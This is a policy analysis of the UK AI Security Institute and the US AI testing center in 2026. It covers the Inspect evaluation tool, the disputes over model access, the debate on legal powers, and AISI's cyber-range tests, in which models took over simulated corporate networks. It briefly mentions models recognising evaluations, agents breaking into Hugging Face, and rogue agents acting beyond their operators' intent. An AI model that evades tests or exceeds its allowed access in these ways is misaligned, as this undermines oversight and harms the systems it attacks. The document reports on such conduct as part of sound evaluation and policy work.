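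In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had grown to over 100 technical staff. The number of models appears to be a running total since 2023 rather than a count for the year. DSIT also described AISI, its own institute, as the world's leading government capability in AI safety and security research.

Those figures measure activity, and DSIT has no headline indicator of its results. Its only key indicator for the goal of trustworthy technology is the share of adults who encounter potentially harmful content or behaviour online. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which is closer to a measure of results, but they don't say how many the companies fixed.

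AISI's leadership changed in 2026. In June, its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, was chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist. By the end of September, Henry de Zoete was director and Leung was stepping down as chief technology officer for personal reasons. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) described Irving as a former chief scientist.

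Leung and Irving helped give the young institute its scientific reputation. Their departure from full-time posts within a few months is a fair test of whether the institute's expertise depends on a few individuals. It is too early to know the result, but a technical staff of more than 100 can absorb such losses better than the 2023 taskforce could have.

### What Inspect does and who uses it

AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, the testing software that it released to the public in May 2024. A tester who uses it writes an evaluation in three parts:

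- a dataset, which holds the tasks and, where they exist, the correct answers
- a solver, which sets out how the model attempts each task, from answering a question once to working through many steps with tools such as a web browser
- a scorer, which grades the result, either against the known answer or by asking another model to judge it

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a practice computer. The dataset describes the computer and the hidden password that proves a successful break-in. The solver gives the model a command line and allows it, say, 100 steps. The scorer checks whether the model returned the right password. Inspect runs the model's commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep them away from real systems, and records each step in a log.

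The log matters because a score alone can mislead. A model may fail because it refused the task or because the practice computer crashed, and it may succeed by finding the password in a file that the tester forgot to remove. Someone who reads the log can tell these cases apart. The tester can also repeat the same evaluation on each new model, which makes it easier to track progress.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, as do AI safety charities around the world. Shared software lets one institute rerun another's test instead of rebuilding it from a written description. Two teams can still get different results from the same test if one gives the model better tools or more attempts. Inspect also does not solve the problem of evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise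 a test whatever software runs it.

The code is part of Britain's technical capacity, and because it is public, no company or foreign government can take it away from AISI. But AISI can use it to judge unreleased models only if it gets access to them.

### Getting the models and telling ministers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through agreements with their developers. In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give the British government early or priority access for safety research, and more companies joined them at the Bletchley summit. DSIT reported in 2026 that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI has also expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a memorandum of understanding on research.

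In return, companies get free testing and safety advice from AISI staff, who have national security knowledge the companies may lack. They can also tell customers and politicians that a government has examined their models. These benefits give companies reason to cooperate while testing is quick and convenient, but less so when a rival is about to release a competing model or the tester is likely to find something embarrassing.

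AISI's results reach ministers in several ways. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), used AISI's measurements of models' growing skill at computer attacks to explain why the government was concerned. The statement also covered incidents over the summer in which AI agents had done things their operators never intended. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organisations that had reported such incidents.

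Individuals also connect AISI to the centre of government. Until the end of September Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and so could report the institute's findings directly to the prime minister. When the Cabinet Office announced Leung's move to vice-chair, it said only that a new adviser would follow "in due course". In August Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director, became head of the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). AISI's directors can also write to the prime minister directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in November.

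These arrangements are quick but informal. Findings that reach the prime minister because the right person holds two jobs may stop getting there once that person leaves. AISI's formal place in government is not entirely clear, because its website still describes it as part of DSIT while the government lists it under the Cabinet Office.

AISI appeared before MPs on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including about how they work with AISI. AISI and senior officials came last, so MPs could compare the institute's account of that relationship with the companies'.

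### The access dispute of autumn 2026

In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models from foreigners. It then dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the model to AISI. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use it, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations in New York the same day.

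Two days later the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American policy on computer security. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also justified the request by saying, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

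Anthropic appears to have complied. It declined to comment, but de Zoete acknowledged that AISI lacked access to its model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. What OpenAI did is less clear, because it also declined to comment and none of the reports describes a particular OpenAI model that AISI requested but did not get.

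On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither Reuters nor Butcher mentions a written guarantee against losing access again, or says whether AISI now receives models at the same time as American testers or after them.

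Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. That figure understates the interruption for Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico broke the story.

#### What the dispute showed

A delay, which is all the White House explicitly asked for, can defeat the purpose of pre-deployment testing. If a company releases a model as soon as American testers finish, AISI gets it at the same time as the public and cannot find flaws before criminals do. AISI could still study the public version of Opus 5.5, but it could not use Mythos 5.1 even as a customer, because the company had limited that model to American organisations.

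The American reasoning had some merit. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) places the request amid growing official concern about how the new models could be used in cyberattacks. If a model can find weaknesses in software, a government has good reason to want its own systems repaired before more people gain access to the model. Britain had the same interest in protecting its own systems but no way to insist on it.

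Before 2026, the main worry about voluntary access was that a company might change its mind. The dispute showed that a company's willingness is not enough, because its home government can also object. Butcher describes the White House's message as an order, whereas Politico and Reuters describe it as a request. If it was a request, the episode is more worrying for Britain, because Washington could close off access without using any legal power.

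The timing also bears on whether state expertise is as useful if alignment is hard as it is if alignment is easy. Washington restricted access because models were becoming more dangerous. If that pattern holds, foreign institutes will have the least reliable access when models are most dangerous, which is when their governments need it most. An estimate of AISI's value that assumes steady access would then be too high for the case where alignment is hard.

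The episode can also be read more favourably. Britain regained access within weeks of losing it, apparently because a minister could raise the matter with another government, which is an option a charity does not have. But one success, reported second-hand, is weak evidence that lobbying would work again, especially if the two governments were in a dispute over something else.

### The debate over legal powers

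Labour won the 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would follow within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. Two years later the government had not introduced the bill.

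It has chosen narrower measures instead. In October 2026, according to Butcher, Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on how companies running critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The rules would apply to a power company that suffers an attack, but would not oblige an AI developer to give AISI a model. By then the United States had moved further on reporting, although its president had often dismissed binding safety requirements. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

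Pressure for a broader law has come from two parliamentary committees. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the existing law patchy and confused, and complained that no single body coordinates it. The committee was mainly concerned with harm that AI is already doing, such as sexualised deepfakes, unfair profiling of prisoners and workers disciplined without good cause. It wanted developers to take more responsibility, because they can now pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wanted an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain. AISI lacks the skills for most of that job, since its staff study what frontier models can do rather than whether an employer has treated a worker fairly.

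In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including one that affects AISI directly, the lack of statutory powers for model access. The report also lists, as separate gaps, the lack of independent checks on safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, controls on models that companies use internally, and a power to stop dangerous activity.

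Parliament could give AISI a right to examine models and leave another body to impose fines or block a release. This would partly address the worry that companies would be less candid with a regulator. AISI says that developers now show it how they build their systems and let it support their safety decisions. They might do so less freely if its staff could punish them for what they revealed. Even with a separate regulator, companies might be more guarded if AISI had to pass on its findings.

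A right of access would also have to be detailed to be useful. The law would have to specify which models it covers, how long before release AISI gets them, and whether AISI may test versions without safeguards, since those tests show what someone who stole the model could do with it. A company could obey a vague law by supplying a nearly finished product two days before launch.

Such a law might not have prevented the September dispute. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain. If the White House told a company not to share a model with AISI, the company would have to defy its own government, break British law or keep the model off the British market. Keeping it off the market would be safest for the company. British users would be protected from an untested product, but AISI would learn nothing about the model, and attackers elsewhere might still use it against British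 targets. A law about sales would give Britain even less control over models that an American company uses only internally.

Legislation would therefore protect AISI much better against a company changing its mind than against an American veto. It might still strengthen Britain's negotiating position, since a company that wanted British customers would have a reason to press Washington for permission. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. AISI needs the companies' cooperation every week, and its findings are among the best evidence for laws that the companies may dislike.

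### The case for work beyond pre-release testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead see the dispute as a reason for AISI to do more work that does not depend on seeing models early. They regard the institute as highly effective so far, but think it can no longer take privileged access for granted, and they note growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits.

One proposal is that AISI should help build a British industry in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and do what their makers claim. Inspect could become the standard software for firms in this industry, which would lower their costs and let them hire people who already know how to use it. AISI could also help set requirements for testers of AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may want domestic firms. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies laboratories and inspectors,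 could then approve firms that meet them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that British AI assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, given enough support, compared with the more than £1 billion they say it adds to the economy now. A forecast that large, from a government trying to promote the industry, is weak evidence of what will happen. The proposal would also make it harder for AISI to criticise firms' work, because AISI would be both helping them succeed and setting the requirements they must meet. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen its remit deliberately.

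Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to lead research on neglected problems together with ARIA, the British agency that funds ambitious, risky science. Candidates include verification, meaning technical ways to check claims about AI, such as whether a developer is keeping to an agreed limit, and a way to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Its reliance on American models weakens that claim, because Chinese officials might reasonably doubt the neutrality of an institute whose work Washington can interrupt with a request.

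Verification research would still be valuable if alignment is hard, because it would help prepare for a halt. It needs engineers and computing equipment far more than access to upcoming models, so AISI could continue it during another dispute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against spreading the technical staff too thin, and say that AISI should not become a research funder or take charge of introducing AI into public services. AISI already funds a modest amount of outside research, including work on alignment, so following their advice might mean cutting that funding. The new work would not replace early access to models. An institute that worked only on standards, software and verification could advise ministers well about AI in general, but it could not warn them about a particular model before its release.

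## The American institute from 2023 to 2026

The US center has one large advantage over AISI because the companies whose models it tests are American, so no foreign government can tell them to withhold a model from the center. Its difficulties have come from its own government. In 2026 the White House removed a director after four days and told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The White House then settled a dispute over two of the most capable models in the world, apparently without giving much weight to the center's findings.

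### A testing body inside a standards agency

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. NIST had tested commercial products such as face recognition systems, and its job did not include punishing the companies that made them. This suited an institute that would depend on voluntary cooperation from companies.

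The location also meant that a worrying result normally had to go through NIST's director and then the commerce secretary before it reached the president. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis on the AI news site Transformer, points out that this could sometimes conflict with the center's concern for safety.

The institute started with about $10 million and gathered a consortium of more than 280 members, including the leading AI companies. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. It then worked with AISI to evaluate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first joint evaluation by the two governments. These details come from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page with a summary written by a language model, so the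 exact figures may not be reliable.

Both companies signed voluntarily, and neither had to act on what the institute found. The arrangement was much like AISI's, but the American institute had far less money.

### What changed in June 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked a Biden order that had called for new safety standards for large AI systems. The institute survived, but the administration left it out of an AI summit in Paris soon afterwards. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on an early draft of the renaming announcement. The draft kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's responsibilities largely the same, including its work with other countries.

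The final version dropped it. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the institute had no power to limit anybody.

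The formal changes were milder. NIST (2025) announced that the center would remain inside the agency and would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The mission list that the nonprofit SSTI reprinted at the time begins with guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, followed by voluntary agreements with developers. The list on the center's current official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with nearly the same words. The center's jobs on that page also include comparing American models with those of adversaries, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

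Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) judged it "more than cosmetic" because the emphasis had moved from safety to standards and innovation.

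The center's work mostly supports MacKenzie. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano stayed as head of AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, another source to treat with some care, the consortium continued and the administration's AI Action Plan gave the center 17 assignments. The same page lists six technical teams at the center by April 2026, covering subjects such as computer security, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents. The center also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies use it. NIST's news list includes that agreement, a joint exercise with AISI, and a report on making the statistics of AI evaluations more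 reliable.

But the mission list does narrow the center's attention in a way that bears on alignment, because the center is supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps someone write an attack program, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model will pursue aims nobody gave it. If alignment is hard, there may be no convincing demonstration until very late. The list mentions covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, so an official who followed it literally would spend little time checking whether American models do what their developers intend.

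### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. Burns was out within days, and accounts differ on how it happened.

A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that the department was grateful for Burns's willingness to serve but had chosen someone else. Sources told Mitchell that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department made that choice. Transformer reported instead that the White House intervened to remove Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes the departure to the Anthropic connection. According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realised where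 Burns had worked.

The accounts may be partly compatible, since a new director can start work before finishing the paperwork. They differ most on who made the decision and why. The White House version is more plausible because the administration was already feuding with Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that earlier in the year the administration had declared the company a supply chain risk for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

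Most people with direct experience of frontier models have worked for at least one of the few companies that build them. If a dispute between the government and one of these companies can disqualify its former employees, a state will find it harder to hire the experts it needs, and candidates will be more reluctant to leave well-paid jobs. Christiano, who had once led alignment work at OpenAI, kept his post, so a past job at an AI company was evidently not disqualifying in itself.

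Chris Fall took over in late April. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so his experience was in running government research rather than working at an AI company.

### The halt to published assessments

In May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website describing the center's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. This made it harder for outsiders to know what the companies had agreed to. The center went on testing models, and the agreements may still have been in force.

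On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks and assigned it to agencies other than the center. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The center could still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

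Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before, so the pressure to silence the center evidently did not come from the whole industry.

It is reasonable to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on how a model found a weakness in a power company's software could help an attacker, and even a summary might hint at where to look. But a government can withhold such details and still publish its general findings, as AISI does. The center's earlier reports had not caused any well-known leak of dangerous information.

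Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued for publication in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the letter. Budd wanted the center to work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which has its own computer security experts, and argued that published findings help outside researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He appealed to national competitiveness rather than fear of losing control of AI, which suggests that a testing body can find supporters who care little about alignment.

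The halt seems to have covered only public assessments of American frontier models. The center released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), and it continued to publish guidance. The Associated Press (AP) therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, in a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

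The public can therefore learn from the US government how well a Chinese model resists misuse, but must rely on the companies, AISI or private testers for comparable facts about American models. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September, when concern about AI incidents was growing, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

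When the center reports only inside the government, nearly all its value depends on whether officials listen. A published finding can also influence customers, journalists, legislators and rival developers, even if the president never reads it.

### The export decision on Mythos and Fable

Within days, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, citing national security, and barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. The company then disabled both models for all its customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* on 13 June. Presumably it could not check every user's citizenship in the short time it had.

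The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Within days of the ban, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article about the model, observed that American restrictions were making freely downloadable models more attractive.

#### What the center knew and who decided

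According to Transformer, Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the models could do, and the center seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline. The government therefore had at least some expert evidence of its own when it acted.

The Commerce Department, which the center is part of, formally made the decision, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Its account draws partly on Politico, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds some detail about the same group.

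| Person | Position in June 2026 | Reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector; later pressed Commerce to help restore access |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Took up Bessent's concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Joined the first discussions, held technical meetings of his own and clashed with Bessent |
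| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Joined the first discussions, but seems to have had less influence than others |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Commerce under secretary for industry and security | Joined the first discussions |
| David Sacks | Former White House adviser on AI | Had the president's ear after leaving the post |
| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director of the National Economic Council | Argued for terms friendlier to industry |
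| Chris Fall | Director of the US center | Received a briefing; held technical meetings on the Monday after the first response |

Politico's list of those who weighed in at the start also included three White House aides, but not Fall. He met Anthropic and administration officials to discuss technical matters on the Monday after the White House first responded. By then, others had made the decision, and the main question was how to undo or adjust it.

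The restriction's form also suggests that test results did not shape it. An evaluation can show that a model helps people break into computers or that a certain trick defeats its safeguards, but neither finding depends on the user's nationality. An order based on such evidence might have required Anthropic to fix a particular safeguard or limit a particular ability. This one applied only to foreigners, so American criminals could still use the models until Anthropic shut them down for everybody. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted to act quickly and used the legal power available, which was export law, and export law covers what foreigners receive.

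The Commerce Department therefore had both people who could test the models, at the center, and authority over export controls, in Kessler's part of the department. Being in the same department was not enough to connect the two. For a government that wants its experts to influence decisions, this result is more discouraging than Britain's, which a lack of legal power could explain.

Transformer relies on unnamed sources and other outlets, and says only that the evaluations "seem to have had little influence". Officials could have used a classified summary of the center's results without telling reporters. Whether foreign allies should have access to a powerful model is also partly a diplomatic question, which experts' advice need not settle. Still, no account of the decision gives the center an important role. Transformer found that the center also had only a marginal role in the decision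 to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the Anthropic case does not look like an exception.

#### Credit in the companies' reports

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model card or system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. These reports are some evidence of which outside testers found problems that the company took seriously. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Transformer notes that neither lists any that the US center found.

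This may mean that the American testers found less. AISI had more than three times as many staff as the American center and, by Transformer's estimate, almost six times the funding. AP puts the funding gap at about eight to one because it counts only the center's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer adds $5 million from a loan. Both estimates imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

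The missing credits might also reflect secrecy. The center may have reported problems that the companies fixed quietly, or asked them not to mention its work, especially after the June halt. Companies also choose whom to thank. The reports are therefore better evidence that AISI contributed something than that the US center contributed nothing. Either way, outsiders have very little evidence of what American taxpayers got for their money.

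Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the United States should be able to do the kind of work AISI does, because the companies are American. The center already had a formal agreement with AISI to share research and testing and, by Transformer's account, employed some of the best technical people in Washington. It lacked AISI's budget and, above all, officials who would use its work.

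### Fall's resignation and a third name

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Mitchell (2026) first reported the resignation on 20 July, in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. A Commerce spokesperson said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as acting head, which Bennet (2026) also reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The center has had no permanent director since.

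As acting head, Raman can keep the center running, and was already responsible for it as part of NIST. But Raman also runs the rest of NIST, whose work ranges from forensic science to manufacturing, and can hardly spend most days on frontier models. A temporary leader is also poorly placed to fight for staff, money or the right to publish. Most candidates for the permanent job will know what happened to Burns.

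In September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By the end of that month, NIST had retitled its main web page on AI, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence* (2017). The center also adopted the term, and by mid-October it was using its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

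The center's mission had not changed, although its name could suggest that it had taken up the most extreme risks, since "superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people. The official list now uses "SI" in place of "AI" but still covers ordinary commercial systems.

The center's work moved closer to alignment at about this time, although its mission list does not reflect this. In October, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly published guidance on preparing for and managing incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems (NSA, 2026). According to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), the guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents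 with rogue agents.

The guidance is a modest example of what a standing team can do. The government could produce it without creating an agency or waiting for a new law because it already employed people who knew how companies test agents. However, companies can ignore the guidance, and the government has no obvious way to learn which ones do.

### Answering to the White House

In early November AP reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. No official had announced this change, and AP did not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) had covered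 in October.

Critics see a loss of independence and fear that the White House could politicise judgments about computer attacks or biological weapons, or that someone could alter or soften the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that the hope is to put nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such bodies. The danger is greatest when a finding is inconvenient. For example, if a test showed that a popular American model was unsafe, the officials receiving the result might be the same ones who had promised the industry light regulation.

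Others argue that the change could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because the Mythos decision showed that a good test is of little use to people who never ask for it. Reporting directly to the White House would remove two layers of management between the testers and the president's advisers. In Britain, AISI gained much of its influence through people who worked for the prime minister, and few people consider that improper.

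The center had also already lost much of its independence. The White House was able to remove its director in April and stop its reports in June, even though its staff formally answered only to the Commerce Department. No law guaranteed the center's independence, although AP calls it an independent division of the department. Congress was still considering bills to give it a legal basis.

The American arrangement is riskier than the British one because it is both informal and hidden. AISI publishes results, and companies credit it in their own reports, so outsiders can sometimes compare its findings with what ministers do. If a White House aide asked the US center to tone down a report on an American model, there might be no published version to compare with the toned-down one and no written rule against such a request. Staff might also be unsure whose instructions to follow if the White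 House and Raman disagreed.

If the center is becoming more prominent, that should eventually show in changes such as a permanent director, a larger budget or an acknowledged role in decisions about new models. None of these was visible when AP published its story. Trump had asked the companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied. The center would be an obvious choice for that job. Earlier in the year, Transformer had relayed reports that the center would have a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary standards for models.

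Control over AI policy has since become more concentrated. In late November Jay Clayton, the country's intelligence chief, took temporary charge of the White House cyber office while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, sought Senate confirmation. Clayton kept his intelligence and AI duties (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). The center now has one powerful official to persuade instead of several rivals, which helps if Clayton wants expert advice but leaves its staff with fewer people to turn to if he doesn't.

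The next day, 24 November, the center asked for public comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. A typical uplift study gives some participants a model and others only ordinary tools, then compares how well they do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, and in early December it was still the center's newest item on NIST's news list. The center can thus tell other testers how to measure the help a model gives a would-be attacker, but it has not resumed publishing the results of its own tests of American models.

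## What state expertise is worth if alignment is easy

If alignment is easy, AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want, so the danger depends on who those people are. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse criminal requests, but someone who downloads a model can train those refusals out. The model then follows that person's instructions as reliably as it followed its developer's. Success in alignment research would not protect a hospital from ransomware, and it might give the attackers a better tool.

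If alignment is easy, the main danger is that people will misuse obedient systems to break into computers, make biological weapons or sway large numbers of voters. A government needs experts to judge how far each new model changes what criminals and hostile states can do, and to tell the people who defend networks how to respond. It also has to choose AI systems for its own use and assess foreign models whose developers don't have to explain them to it.

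If alignment is easy, testers' results are also more reliable, because an obedient model told to break into a practice network will try its best even if it recognises the test.

### AISI's attack tests in 2026

AISI has measured models' skill at cyberattacks since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a target and retrieve hidden text. Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI* reports that success on tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

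These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to complete dozens of steps in sequence across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

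The result was limited because the network was weakly defended, nobody was monitoring it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the machinery. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected firms once it had access to their networks, and that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

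Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the ranges, and AISI took its results as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed the second range.

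AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own accounts and administrators, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection software. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build the test, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no password. They had to recover a scrambled copy of the research section's main administrator's password, which would give them control of that section's Windows machines.

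| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A planted chain of 32 steps | No planted route |
| Defences | No defensive software and no defenders | Automatic protection software, but nobody responding to alarms |
| First models to solve it | Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, in 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 runs that finished |

The two OpenAI models succeeded the first time AISI tried them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

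Some of the test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so a member of the public could not have got the same results from the released versions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists others. A mistake in the range's router let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could skip breaking into an outward-facing machine first. A Windows feature that protects stored login secrets was off for technical reasons, although the goal was to steal such a secret. No human was on duty to notice an intruder that stayed for 15 hours.

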